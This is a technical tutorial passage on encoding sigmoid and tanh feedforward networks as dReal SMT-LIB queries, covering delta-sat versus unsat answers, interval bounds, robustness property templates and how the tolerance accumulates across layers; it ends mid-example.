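# Encoding sigmoid and tanh neural networks as dReal queries, and the network sizes reached

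## What dReal is asked about a network, and what its answers mean

dReal is an open-source solver for formulas over the real numbers. It belongs to the SMT solvers (short for satisfiability modulo theories), programs that take a logical formula containing arithmetic and either search out values that make it true or establish that no such values exist. dReal accepts polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and tanh in its formulas, which makes it usable on neural networks whose neurons compute smooth curves. Researchers have applied it to networks that steer a car along a path and to networks that estimate the distance to a lane marker. In such settings a test on sampled inputs, however large, leaves infinitely many inputs untried, and a proof covers them all. dReal works with a numerical tolerance, so its two possible answers differ in strength: "unsat" is a proof, and "delta-sat"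 is only a lead.

### The network, the property and its negation

A feedforward network turns an input vector into an output vector through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to every component of the result. A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum plus bias that enters its activation function. The last layer usually has weights and biases but no activation function. Training fixes the weights and biases before verification starts, so they enter the formula as constants.

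The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are both smooth activation functions. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)), rises from −1 to 1. Early work on network verification mostly concerned ReLU, which returns max(0, x) and so has two straight pieces that linear solvers can handle. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) used dReal because dReal is not limited to piecewise linear functions.

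A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to follow by hand. Let x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], and let

- h1 = tanh(x1 + x2)
- h2 = tanh(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

All weights are 1 or −1 and all biases are 0. The output is largest at x1 = 0, x2 = 1. The pre-activations there are 1 and −1, so y = 2·tanh(1) ≈ 1.523. Moving x1 away from 0 raises one of the two tanh terms by less than it lowers the other, because tanh flattens as its argument grows.

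Suppose that y must never exceed 1.6. This is a property of the form "every input in this box gives an output in that set". Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, write it as an implication: if the input satisfies a constraint ξ and u is the network's output, then u satisfies ψ. The implication has to hold for all inputs, whereas a satisfiability solver looks for one. Given the property itself, the solver could return x1 = x2 = 0, where y = 0, and that would establish nothing about the rest of the box. The user therefore submits the negation, the violation query, which states that some allowed input breaks the property:

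−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 − x2) ≥ 1.6

If no point satisfies this formula, the property holds everywhere in the box. If some point does, that point is a counterexample. (The exact negation of y ≤ 1.6 is y > 1.6. Writing ≥ includes the boundary, so an unsat answer proves the slightly stronger y < 1.6.)

The same inversion works for statements about sets of states. To show that the initial states of their car lie inside a region L, Tuncali and colleagues had dReal search for an initial state outside L. To show that L contains no unsafe state, they had it search for an unsafe state in L. They needed dReal to return unsat on both queries.

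### How the search runs

dReal's method is interval constraint propagation. It starts from the box of all allowed values and computes, for each expression in the formula, an interval that is certain to contain every value the expression takes on the box. For tanh this is easy, since the function is increasing: over [l, u] its range is exactly [tanh(l), tanh(u)]. Trouble comes when an input occurs more than once. Over the whole box of the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 both lie within ±0.964 and interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1.928. No input attains that value. For h1 to reach 0.964, x1 must be 1, and for h2 to reach −0.964, x1 must be −1. Interval evaluation bounds the two neurons separately and loses the fact that they share their inputs.

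A bound of 1.928 does not exclude y ≥ 1.6, so evaluation alone cannot decide whether y reaches 1.6 until the box is smaller. The table lists the halves of x1's range nearest to the maximum at (0, 1), with x2 left at its full range.

| Range of x1 | Largest x1 + x2 | Smallest x1 − x2 | Bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 2 | −2 | 1.928 | split |
| [0, 1] | 2 | −1 | 1.726 | split |
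| [0.5, 1] | 2 | −0.5 | 1.426 | discard |
| [0, 0.5] | 1.5 | −1 | 1.667 | split |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.540 | discard |
| [0, 0.25] | 1.25 | −1 | 1.610 | split |
| [0.125, 0.25] | 1.25 | −0.875 | 1.552 | discard |
| [0, 0.125] | 1.125 | −1 | 1.571 | discard |

The negative half of x1 is a mirror image, so seven splits and eight discarded boxes prove the property. The boxes are narrowest near x1 = 0, where the true output comes closest to 1.6. A threshold closer to 1.523 would need even narrower boxes.

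The choice of variable to split matters a good deal. If the search had halved only x2, it would never have finished by evaluation, because the box with x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 just below 1 keeps the bound 1.928 however thin it becomes. *Evaluating Branching Heuristics in Interval Constraint Propagation for Satisfiability* (2019) gives another two-variable example, in which splitting on one variable ends the search in one step and splitting on the other takes three.

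Practical solvers also shrink boxes without splitting them. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) call this pruning in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, the paper that set out the theory behind dReal. Their example is the constraint x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. Any y above 2 would make y² too large, so one step can cut y to [0, 2]. Their algorithm keeps a stack of boxes. It takes one off and prunes it with each constraint until nothing more changes. If the box is now empty, the algorithm drops it. If every side of the box is narrower than a preset width, the algorithm stops and returns δ-sat. Otherwise it splits the box and puts both halves back on the stack. If the stack becomes empty, it returns unsat.

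In the example, pruning is stronger than the table suggests. Since h1 is at most 0.964, the requirement h1 − h2 ≥ 1.6 implies h2 ≤ −0.636, and so x1 − x2 ≤ −0.751. Because x2 is at most 1, x1 is at most 0.249. The same reasoning from h1 gives x1 ≥ −0.249. A second round on the smaller box narrows x1 to about ±0.022, where interval evaluation gives y ≤ 1.542, below the required 1.6. A pruning step that works backwards from the output to the inputs in this way therefore empties the box without a split. The number of splits a query needs thus depends on the pruning as well as on the network.

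### Unsat and delta-sat

The user chooses a positive number δ, the tolerance by which dReal may relax each constraint. For an equation f = 0 the relaxed constraint is |f| ≤ δ. For an inequality t ≥ 0 it is t ≥ −δ, as *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) defines it. In the definition by Gao and colleagues the ranges of the variables stay as they are and only the constraints loosen. The solver then returns one of two answers:

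- unsat: no point satisfies the original formula
- delta-sat: some point satisfies the relaxed formula

The tolerance does not weaken an unsat answer, which the dReal website describes as exact. Gao and colleagues require that pruning never remove a genuine solution, so if the search discards every box, no solution exists. For a violation query, unsat therefore proves the property for the network as a mathematical function with the constants written in the formula. It does not by itself prove the property for the running program. Tuncali and colleagues, who trained and simulated their controller in MATLAB, had to assume that the deployed controller uses the same weights and functions as the dReal query.

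Delta-sat is a weaker answer than unsat. Every solution of the original formula also satisfies the relaxed one, but the reverse isn't always true, so a delta-sat answer means the network may or may not violate the property. If only the relaxed formula has a solution, unsat and delta-sat are both correct, and Gao and colleagues allow a solver to return either.

Three thresholds for the example show the cases, with δ = 0.001 and the network written as a single expression in x1 and x2:

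- y ≥ 1.6 relaxes to y ≥ 1.599. The maximum is 1.523, so neither formula has a solution and unsat is the only correct answer.
- y ≥ 1.5 has solutions near (0, 1), so delta-sat is the only correct answer.
- y ≥ 1.5235 has no solution, but it relaxes to y ≥ 1.5225, which has some. dReal may return unsat or delta-sat, and a user who receives delta-sat learns only that the property holds by less than 0.001 or fails.

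In the third case, rerunning dReal with a smaller δ can resolve the question. If each hidden neuron has its own equation, each equation has its own slack of δ, and these slacks can accumulate from layer to layer.

dReal's default for δ is 0.001, and the option for changing it is called precision. With a delta-sat answer the solver returns a small interval for each variable rather than a point. In the example in the dReal code repository, a query on sin(x) + cos(y) = z, the interval for x runs from 1.24723 to 1.24758. Published descriptions sometimes promise more. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, write that a satisfiable property yields concrete values for which it holds. dReal's own statement is that the returned solutions satisfy a δ-perturbed form of the formula, and that is the safer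 reading.

### Why accept a tolerance at all

Nobody knows whether an exact solver can exist for sigmoid and tanh networks, meaning an algorithm that answers every violation query correctly and always finishes. The difficulty comes from the exponential function. Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the usual logical connectives and quantifiers. It is unknown whether this is still true when the exponential function is added. This question, called Tarski's exponential function problem, has been open since the 1950s, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists it as open.

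A neuron that computes h = σ(z) satisfies (e^z + 1)·h = e^z, and a tanh neuron satisfies a similar equation, so a violation query with rational weights and a polynomial property can be rewritten as a formula with exponentials. A positive solution to Tarski's problem would therefore give an exact decision procedure for these networks. Ivanov and colleagues state that the queries are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. This unproved conjecture in number theory would imply a positive answer to Tarski's problem.

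The other half is that an exact procedure for networks would solve Tarski's problem. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved this, but for networks that may also contain NLReLU, a less common activation equal to ln(max(0, x) + 1). They use it to build the natural logarithm out of activations. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x),

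and from the logarithm they recover multiplication and a restricted form of the exponential, which is enough. Their proof does not go through without NLReLU, and they list its removal as future work. So for networks with only sigmoid and tanh, the published result runs in one direction: a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make verification decidable, while verification might turn out to be decidable by some easier route.

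For networks with a single hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues replace each input by its exponential, which turns the sigmoids into ratios of polynomials so that Tarski's algorithm applies to the query. This step requires certain constants to be rational, among them e^(b/d) for each input bound b, where d is a common denominator of the weights. The two-neuron example has one hidden layer but fails this condition, because its input bounds are ±1 and its weights are whole numbers, so e itself would have to be rational. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because weights arbitrarily close to the original ones can meet the theorem's requirements, but a proof about the altered network is not a proof about the original.

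A tolerance removes the obstacle, as Gao and colleagues show. Their procedure lays a grid over the box, fine enough that every point has a nearby grid point at which each function in the formula differs by at most δ/4. It then computes every function at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If the computed values of all the required functions are below δ/2 in size at some grid point, that point satisfies the relaxed formula and the answer is delta-sat. Otherwise, at every grid point some required function is at least 3δ/8 away from zero, hence at least δ/8 away at all points near it, and the original formula has no solution. The procedure always ends because it never has to establish that a number is exactly zero. It works for any functions that a computer can approximate as closely as desired over a bounded box, including sigmoid, tanh and their compositions.

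The grid is used in the proof but is impractical to compute with. For the two-neuron example with δ = 0.001, it would have more than 250 million points over the inputs alone, whereas interval evaluation needed eight boxes. Allowing a tolerance does not make the problem easy in general. Gao and colleagues show that the relaxed problem with exponentials is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Even this result assumes a fixed set of functions and fixed bounds on the variables, because evaluating nested functions can take time exponential in the depth of nesting, and a deep network is a formula of nested functions.

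## Writing the activations, the weights and the property as a formula

dReal reads queries from text files in SMT-LIB, a common language for SMT solvers that Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026) define in *The SMT-LIB Standard*. The file for a network follows the order of the computation: the bounds on the inputs, the activation functions, the layers with their weights, and last the negated condition on the output. A script can produce nearly all of it. Its author has one choice to make that strongly affects the search, namely which of several equal formulas to use for sigmoid or tanh.

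### The two-neuron network as a file

For the network y = tanh(x1 + x2) − tanh(x1 − x2) and the property that y never exceeds 1.6, the complete file is:

```
(set-logic QF_NRA)

(declare-fun x1 () Real)
(declare-fun x2 () Real)

(assert (<= (- 1.0) x1))
(assert (<= x1 1.0))
(assert (<= (- 1.0) x2))
(assert (<= x2 1.0))

(define-fun act ((z Real)) Real
  (- 1.0 (/ 2.0 (+ (exp (* 2.0 z)) 1.0))))

(assert (>= (- (act (+ x1 x2)) (act (- x1 x2))) 1.6))

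(check-sat)
(exit)
```

SMT-LIB puts each operator before its arguments, so (+ x1 x2) means x1 + x2. The first line specifies the kind of problem, quantifier-free nonlinear real arithmetic. The define-fun command defines act(z) as 1 − 2/(e^(2z) + 1), which equals tanh(z). The last assertion contains both the layers and the negated property.

Each of the four bounds needs its own line. According to dReal's source documentation, the solver applies an assertion directly to its search box when it can, such as when the assertion bounds a single variable. If the script omits a bound, the box has an infinite side, and the search is no longer guaranteed to end.

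In this small network every weight is 1 or −1, so the file contains no multiplication by weights. In general a neuron with incoming values v1 and v2, weights 0.37 and −1.2, and bias 0.05 becomes

```
(act (+ (* 0.37 v1) (* (- 1.2) v2) 0.05))
```

Each row of layer ℓ's weight matrix W_ℓ contains the weights for one such expression. If the output layer has an activation function, the formula includes it too. For example, Tuncali and colleagues used tanh for every activation function in their car controller.

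If other solvers are to read the file, its numbers should follow standard SMT-LIB syntax. SMT-LIB has no negative literals, so −1.0 is written with the minus operator as (- 1.0). dReal also accepts negative literals, and the example on its website uses -7.0. SMT-LIB decimals have no exponent, so a script should print a weight of 1.2e-05 as 0.000012.

The command `dreal --precision 0.001 --model net.smt2` runs the query, and the `--model` option makes dReal print a small interval for each variable if the answer is delta-sat. dReal also has a Python binding, in which a user builds the formula from Python expressions and passes it to `CheckSatisfiability`. This is often more convenient for a network, because a loop over the weight matrices can build the formula directly, without generating an SMT-LIB file.

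A mistake in the script usually produces a valid formula for a different network. PyTorch stores a weight matrix with one row per neuron and Keras with one column per neuron, so a square matrix can be transposed by mistake without causing an error message. A quick test is to fix the inputs at a point where the trained network's output is known and check with dReal whether a clearly different output is possible. In the example, x1 = x2 = 0.5 gives y = tanh(1) ≈ 0.762, so dReal should return unsat for these inputs with the condition "y ≤ 0.752 or y ≥ 0.772". Testing a few such points will generally reveal a transposed matrix, a missing bias or the wrong activation function.

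### exp, tanh and sigmoid in dReal

dReal's documentation has no complete list of the function names its parser accepts. The examples on the website and in the code repository use sin, cos and arcsin. That dReal can reason about tanh doesn't settle whether a particular version knows the function by name, since a user can always build tanh from exp, as the file above does.

A short test answers the question for an installed copy:

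```
(set-logic QF_NRA)
(declare-fun x () Real)
(assert (<= 0.0 x))
(assert (<= x 2.0))
(assert (>= (tanh x) 0.97))
(check-sat)
```

The correct answer is unsat, since tanh(2) ≈ 0.964. A parsing error means that dReal does not recognize the name tanh. If dReal does recognize it, the two-neuron file can use tanh without defining it. A user's own definition should have a different name, such as "act", because redefining a built-in function may cause an error. The documentation mentions no sigmoid function, so a file that uses sigmoid should define it.

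Files meant for more than one solver are safer with exp. The *Theory Reference* page in the manual of cvc5, another SMT solver, lists exp, the trigonometric functions and their inverses. The first line of the file still has to change, because cvc5 requires the logic QF_NRAT for formulas with these functions, while dReal's own example declares QF_NRA for a formula with sin and cos.

### Equal formulas with different intervals

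The textbook definition of tanh is a poor choice for dReal. For x in [−2, 2], e^x and e^(−x) both range over [0.135, 7.389], so interval arithmetic bounds the numerator e^x − e^(−x) by [−7.25, 7.25] and the denominator e^x + e^(−x) by [0.27, 14.78]. The bounds on the quotient are then ±7.25/0.27, or about ±26.8, although tanh always lies in (−1, 1). To reach 26.8, e^x would have to be 7.389 in the numerator and 0.135 in the denominator at the same time.

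| Function | Formula | Times x occurs | Interval for x in [−2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)) | 4 | [−26.8, 26.8] |
| tanh | (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1) | 2 | [−0.964, 52.6] |
| tanh | 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1) | 1 | [−0.964, 0.964] |
| sigmoid | e^x/(1 + e^x) | 2 | [0.016, 6.51] |
| sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | 1 | [0.119, 0.881] |

The last formula for each function gives the exact range, because interval evaluation loses nothing except rounding when every variable occurs only once in an expression built from continuous operations. Other forms in which x occurs only once work equally well. For the sigmoid, (1 + tanh(x/2))/2 is tight if dReal accepts tanh by name. For tanh, 2/(1 + e^(−2x)) − 1 is the formula computed by MATLAB's tansig function, which Tuncali and colleagues used for their controller.

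Splitting the box repairs a loose formula only slowly. With the textbook quotient, the interval for x in [1, 2] is [0.30, 2.54], where the true range is [0.76, 0.96]. For x in [1.9, 2] it is [0.867, 1.063], still above 1. For a narrow interval of half-width r around a point c, the quotient gives roughly tanh(c) ± r·(1 + |tanh c|), whereas the true range is roughly tanh(c) ± r·(1 − tanh² c). Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which the quotient exaggerates the width:

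1/(1 − |tanh c|)

The factor is 1 at c = 0, about 4 at c = 1 and about 200 at c = 3. The bounds are therefore worst for neurons deep in the flat part of the curve, which ought to be the easiest to bound.

In the two-neuron example, the quotient bounds y by 53.6 on the whole box, while the tight formula bounds it by 1.928. Even with x1 fixed at 0, the quotient gives 6.39, because x2 makes both pre-activations range over [−1, 1], so the search has to split x2 as well. At the maximum, (0, 1), the pre-activations are 1 and −1, so boxes near it must be about four times narrower along each input for the quotient to bound y as well as the tight formula does.

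Nesting layers widens the bounds further. If a second-layer neuron has a single incoming weight of 1 from a first-layer neuron with bounds ±26.8, the quotient bounds its output by about 10^23. Written out in full, the formula also quadruples in length with every layer, because the pre-activation appears four times in each tanh. Pruning recovers some of the lost precision, but it relies on the same kind of interval operations. According to dReal's source documentation, dReal keeps a constraint on its list for further splitting until the constraint's interval either proves it on the box or is narrower than δ. Wide intervals therefore mean more work, though how much more depends on the query. The widths above were computed exactly for one evaluation and do not predict run times.

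### Large pre-activations

In double-precision arithmetic, e^x exceeds the largest representable number once x passes about 709.8. Beyond that point, an ordinary program that computes e^x/(1 + e^x) divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". Interval arithmetic still gives correct bounds, but they may be too wide to be useful. For x in [710, 720], it bounds e^x only between the largest finite number and infinity, and the quotient of two such intervals runs from 0 to infinity. Splitting the interval for x does not help, because e^x overflows on both halves.

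The single-occurrence forms still give usable bounds when the exponential overflows. In 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an infinite upper bound on e^(−x) gives the sigmoid a lower bound of 0. In 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1), the exponential overflows earlier, at x ≈ 355, and the result is a negligibly narrow interval ending at 1. Numerical libraries often avoid overflow by switching between two sigmoid formulas according to the sign of x. Copying that switch into a dReal query is unnecessary, and probably harmful because dReal eliminates if-then-else expressions by adding new variables.

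Pre-activations near 700 are rare in a trained network with scaled inputs, but the solver can still produce them as bounds. If 50 neurons with output bounds of ±26.8 feed the next layer with weights of 1, the next pre-activation has bounds of ±1,340, and the textbook quotient returns an unbounded interval. With the tight formula, the same pre-activation has bounds of ±48.2.

### Templates for negated properties

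The query keeps the input conditions unchanged and negates only the output condition. Three properties cover most uses. In the table, x⁰ is a fixed reference input, y⁰ is the network's output at x⁰, ε is the allowed change in each input, and τ is the change in an output that counts as too large.

| Property | Input conditions | Negated output condition |
|---|---|---|
| The output stays between a and b | l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for every input i | y ≤ a or y ≥ b |
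| Near x⁰, each output of a regression network moves by less than τ | x_i⁰ − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x_i⁰ + ε for every input i | for at least one output j: y_j ≤ y_j⁰ − τ or y_j ≥ y_j⁰ + τ |
| Near x⁰, a classifier keeps the label c | x_i⁰ − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x_i⁰ + ε for every input i | for at least one other class j: z_j ≥ z_c |

The second and third properties are forms of local robustness. Robustness, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls the most-studied correctness property of neural networks, means that small changes of the input should not change the output. A regression network returns numbers that nearly always change a little, so its user has to choose τ. In the two-neuron example, take x⁰ = (0, 0), where y⁰ = 0, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.25. The inputs now lie in [−0.1, 0.1] and the output condition is

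```
(assert (or
  (<= (- (act (+ x1 x2)) (act (- x1 x2))) (- 0.25))
  (>= (- (act (+ x1 x2)) (act (- x1 x2))) 0.25)))
```

The largest output in this box is 2·tanh(0.1) ≈ 0.199, so the property holds and unsat is the right answer.

The property requires every output to stay within its limits, so one output beyond one limit is enough to break it. The script must therefore join the violations with "or". With "and", the formula would require an output to be both below −0.25 and above 0.25, which is impossible, and dReal would return unsat for any network. Nothing in the answer would reveal the mistake, which is a good reason to run each new template once on a property known to be false.

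A network with m outputs gives 2m alternatives, and a classifier with k classes gives k − 1. dReal accepts them as one disjunction, but each can also be a separate query. The property then holds only if every query returns unsat. Separate queries can run in parallel, and a delta-sat answer shows which output or class caused it.

Many classifiers end in a softmax, which turns the scores z_1, …, z_k into probabilities e^(z_i)/(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_k)). It is better to leave this function out of the query. All the probabilities share a denominator, so the class with the largest score also has the largest probability, and the query can compare the scores directly. This also avoids another quotient that interval arithmetic bounds loosely. With two classes and both scores in [−2, 2], interval arithmetic allows a "probability" of up to 27.3. Albarghouthi defines the class as the index of the largest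 output and assumes that no ties occur. The condition z_j ≥ z_c counts a tie as a violation, so an unsat answer doesn't need that assumption. The tolerance δ now applies to scores, so at the default setting dReal may return delta-sat if a label wins by less than 0.001 somewhere in the box.

Some properties require a probability above a threshold. With two classes, "the probability of class 1 is at least 0.9" can be written as z_1 − z_2 ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.197, again without exponentials. If the network has one sigmoid output and a cut-off at 0.5, the predicted class depends only on the sign of the final pre-activation.

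The input conditions in the table let each input vary independently by up to ε. Limiting the Euclidean distance from x⁰ requires one more assertion, which bounds the sum of the squared differences. The individual bounds should stay in the file because they define the search box. Checking robustness around every possible input, rather than only around a fixed x⁰, requires two copies of the network in one formula and twice as many input variables.

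### From the formula to the running network

dReal reasons about a function on the real numbers. It guards against the rounding errors of its own calculations: the interval work rests on Ibex, a library whose intervals account for round-off and for the approximation of real numbers by floating-point numbers. dReal's website also describes an option that writes out a proof and a separate checker for unsat answers, though the checker may not terminate, and the option list in dReal4's code repository does not include it. None of this covers the arithmetic of the device on which the network will run.

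**Weights.** A script that prints weights to four decimals changes each by up to 0.00005. For a neuron with 100 inputs in [−1, 1], this can shift the pre-activation by about 0.005, five times dReal's default δ. Printing more digits reduces the error and has no downside. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, and a single-precision network stores it as 0.100000001490116…, so even a short decimal may differ slightly from the deployed weight. dReal's source contains a routine that reads a decimal string as a tiny interval, rounding once down and once up. This preserves the decimal in the file but does not recover the stored weight. The Python binding is simpler because Python's floating-point numbers represent every single- or double-precision weight exactly.

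Most training pipelines rescale the data, for example from a motor speed of 0 to 6,000 revolutions per minute to a number between 0 and 1. The network in the formula then takes scaled inputs, so bounds in physical units need the same scaling, either before they enter the file or as an extra step in the formula. In this example, an ε of 0.01 on the scaled input means 60 revolutions per minute. Bounds on a scaled output must be converted in the same way. Tuncali and colleagues include any input preprocessing in their definition of the controller function. Scaling also helps the search, because the branching routine described in dReal's source documentation splits the widest side of the box. An input from 0 to 6,000 would be halved 13 times before an input from 0 to 1 was halved once.

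**Arithmetic and activation functions.** The deployed network rounds after each operation, and its exp or tanh is an approximation that varies between libraries. Tuncali and colleagues faced a similar problem in their own method, which used MATLAB to simulate the car and dReal to check the result. The two programs may interpret the exponential function and the weights slightly differently. They treated MATLAB's version as an approximation and used it only to propose a candidate for the proof. dReal checks the candidate against its own formula, so an error in MATLAB can produce a bad candidate but not a false proof. The method still assumes that the deployed controller matches the dReal queries, which isn't exactly true because no deployed controller computes with exact real numbers.

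A margin in the query can close the gap if someone can bound the error. Let E_ℓ be the largest error in any output of layer ℓ, R_ℓ the largest sum of absolute weights in a row of W_ℓ, r_ℓ the error in the pre-activations due to rounded weights and sums, and η the error of the deployed activation function. Then

E_ℓ ≤ s·(R_ℓ·E_(ℓ−1) + r_ℓ) + η

where s is the steepest slope of the activation function, 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. As an illustration, take tanh layers of 50 neurons with R_ℓ = 10, inputs in [−1, 1] and single-precision arithmetic. The worst-case rounding error of a sum is then about 0.00003, and if η is negligible, E grows to 0.00033 after the second layer and 0.0033 after the third. Real errors are usually far smaller than this bound. In 16-bit arithmetic the first layer alone has a worst-case error of about 0.25, and a margin of that size would swamp most properties.

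Implementations on small processors sometimes replace tanh with a lookup table, which makes η the main term. In the two-neuron example, an error of up to η in each tanh changes y by up to 2η, so the query must use the condition y ≥ 1.6 − 2η. With η = 0.01 the threshold is 1.58, which is above the true maximum of 1.523, and an unsat result also covers the table-based network. With η = 0.04 the threshold falls to 1.52, so the formula has solutions and dReal must return delta-sat even if the deployed network's output never exceeds 1.6.

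## Keeping hidden neurons as variables or substituting them

The file for the two-neuron network declares no variable for either hidden neuron. It replaces h1 and h2 by their expressions in x1 and x2, so the whole network sits inside one inequality. This is the substituted encoding. The neuron-variable encoding instead declares each hidden neuron as a real variable and adds an equation that fixes its value. For the same network, it replaces the output condition by these lines:

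```
(declare-fun h1 () Real)
(declare-fun h2 () Real)

(assert (<= (- 1.0) h1))
(assert (<= h1 1.0))
(assert (<= (- 1.0) h2))
(assert (<= h2 1.0))

(assert (= h1 (act (+ x1 x2))))
(assert (= h2 (act (- x1 x2))))

(assert (>= (- h1 h2) 1.6))
```

The bounds on the inputs and the definition of act stay the same. Since x1 and x2 determine h1 and h2, the two formulas describe the same violations, and an exact solver would give the same answer for both. dReal may answer them differently because it relaxes every constraint by δ, and the second formula has three such constraints while the first has one. The search also differs because h1 and h2 are now dimensions of the box that dReal searches. These effects are modest with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, substitution can make the formula very large, while keeping neurons as variables can make the effective tolerance much larger than δ.

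### Splitting on hidden variables

For a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the box has two dimensions if the hidden neurons are substituted and 194 if they are kept as variables. dReal's documented rule is to split the widest dimension, with no exception for variables that an equation already determines, so dReal may split on a hidden neuron whenever that neuron's interval is the widest.

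Splitting the range of a hidden neuron can achieve very little. If dReal halves the range of h1 at 0 in the two-neuron network, the upper half implies x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Every x1 between −1 and 1 still has an x2 that satisfies this inequality, so neither input range shrinks, and h2 keeps its full range. The same holds for the lower half, so the search now has two boxes with the same input ranges as before. Halving the range of x1 would have narrowed the ranges of both neurons.

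Local robustness queries are especially prone to this problem. If each input may vary by ±0.01, its range has width 0.02. A neuron whose absolute weights add up to 5 then has a pre-activation range of width 0.1, and near 0, where the slope of tanh is close to 1, its output range is about as wide. dReal would halve this neuron's range three times before an input had the widest range. Rescaling the inputs avoids this. The script declares variables t_i between −1 and 1 and writes x_i⁰ + 0.01·t_i wherever the input x_i occurs. The inputs now have width 2, and dReal splits them first. The change adds no equation, so it introduces no extra tolerance.

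For the same reason, it's better not to declare separate variables for pre-activations. Their ranges can be tens of units wide, and dReal would split them first.

**Bounds on hidden variables.** Each tanh variable needs the bounds −1 and 1, and each sigmoid variable 0 and 1, so that the box starts out finite. Tighter bounds from plain interval arithmetic, such as ±0.9641 for h1 and h2, add little, because dReal's first round of pruning computes them anyway. Bounds from a stronger method can save real work. On [−2, 2], tanh lies between two parallel lines:

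−0.1992 + 0.5815·z ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 0.1992 + 0.5815·z

Applying the upper line to h1 and the lower line to h2 gives

h1 − h2 ≤ 0.3984 + 0.5815·(x1 + x2) − 0.5815·(x1 − x2) = 0.3984 + 1.163·x2 ≤ 1.5614

The terms in x1 cancel, which interval arithmetic could not do, and the property y ≤ 1.6 follows without any splits. Bound propagation methods carry lines or intervals like these through the network layer by layer. In a deeper network, a script can compute such bounds for every hidden neuron and add them to the file as assertions on the neuron variables. The substituted encoding has no neuron variables, so each assertion would have to repeat the neuron's whole expression.

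The script must round these bounds outward. If the bounds exclude values that a neuron can take, they may also exclude a real violation, and an unsat answer then doesn't prove that no violation exists.

### How large the substituted expression becomes

With one hidden layer, both encodings contain each activation once. With two layers of width m, the output depends on m neurons of the second layer, and the expression for each of them contains all m neurons of the first. Written out in full, the formula then has m activations from the second layer and m² from the first. For L layers the total is

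m + m² + … + m^L

| Hidden layers of width 64 | Activations, substituted | Activations, neuron variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 4,160 | 128 |
| 3 | 266,304 | 192 |

These counts are for one output, and the substituted count grows in proportion to the number of outputs. Substitution also repeats the weights. For two inputs and three layers, the substituted formula contains 790,592 weights and the neuron-variable formula contains 8,384. At 20 characters per weight, the substituted file would take about 16 megabytes and the other about 170 kilobytes.

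A solver can avoid this growth by storing each repeated subexpression once and pointing to it wherever it occurs. It is not established whether dReal does this throughout. dReal's documentation lists its expression classes in a namespace named after Drake, a robotics software toolbox, and its expressions are made of objects called expression cells. Drake's documentation shows that these cells cannot be copied. In smats, a separate library with the same class names, an expression holds a shared pointer to a cell, so copying the expression copies only the pointer. The similar names don't prove that dReal follows the same design, but if it does, a Python loop that builds layer 2 from the expressions for layer 1 would need little memory. dReal must then convert the formula into Ibex's format, and the description of the converter does not show whether it visits every occurrence separately. If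 it does, it writes out the full expression anyway.

SMT-LIB's `let` construct names a repeated term, which shortens the file but doesn't guarantee that the solver keeps the term shared in memory.

A user can test whether an installed copy of dReal shares repeated subexpressions or copies them by substituting the hidden neurons in networks of width 16 and measuring memory and time as layers are added. Written out in full, the expressions contain 16, 272, 4,368 and 69,904 activations for one to four layers. If the bounds fix every input to a single value and the output condition is clearly false there, almost no search is needed, and dReal uses memory and time mostly to build and evaluate the formula. Growth roughly in proportion to depth would then indicate sharing, while growth by a factor near 16 per layer would indicate copying.

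The choice between keeping hidden neurons as variables and substituting them could matter for networks that researchers use. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) reports that dReal ran out of memory on some tanh networks with two or three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Expression growth is one of several possible causes.

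### How the tolerance accumulates

In the neuron-variable encoding, dReal may let a hidden variable differ from the neuron's true value by up to δ. The next layer starts from these slightly wrong values and adds its own deviation. Let e_l be the largest difference in layer l between the solver's values and the values the network computes from the same inputs. The inputs have no error, so e_0 = 0.

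For neuron i in layer l, the relaxed equation is

|h_i − a(z_i)| ≤ δ

Here a is the activation function and z_i is the pre-activation computed from the solver's values for layer l − 1. The true pre-activation differs from z_i by at most the sum of |W_ij|·e_(l−1) over the incoming weights. This is at most ‖W_l‖·e_(l−1), where ‖W_l‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the layer's weight matrix. As with rounding errors in a deployed network, the activation function then multiplies this difference by at most its steepest slope s (1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid). Adding δ gives

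e_l ≤ s·‖W_l‖·e_(l−1) + δ

In this example, the network has three tanh layers and an output layer, each with norm 5, and the query uses δ = 0.001. The output also has its own variable and equation.

- Layer 1: 0.001
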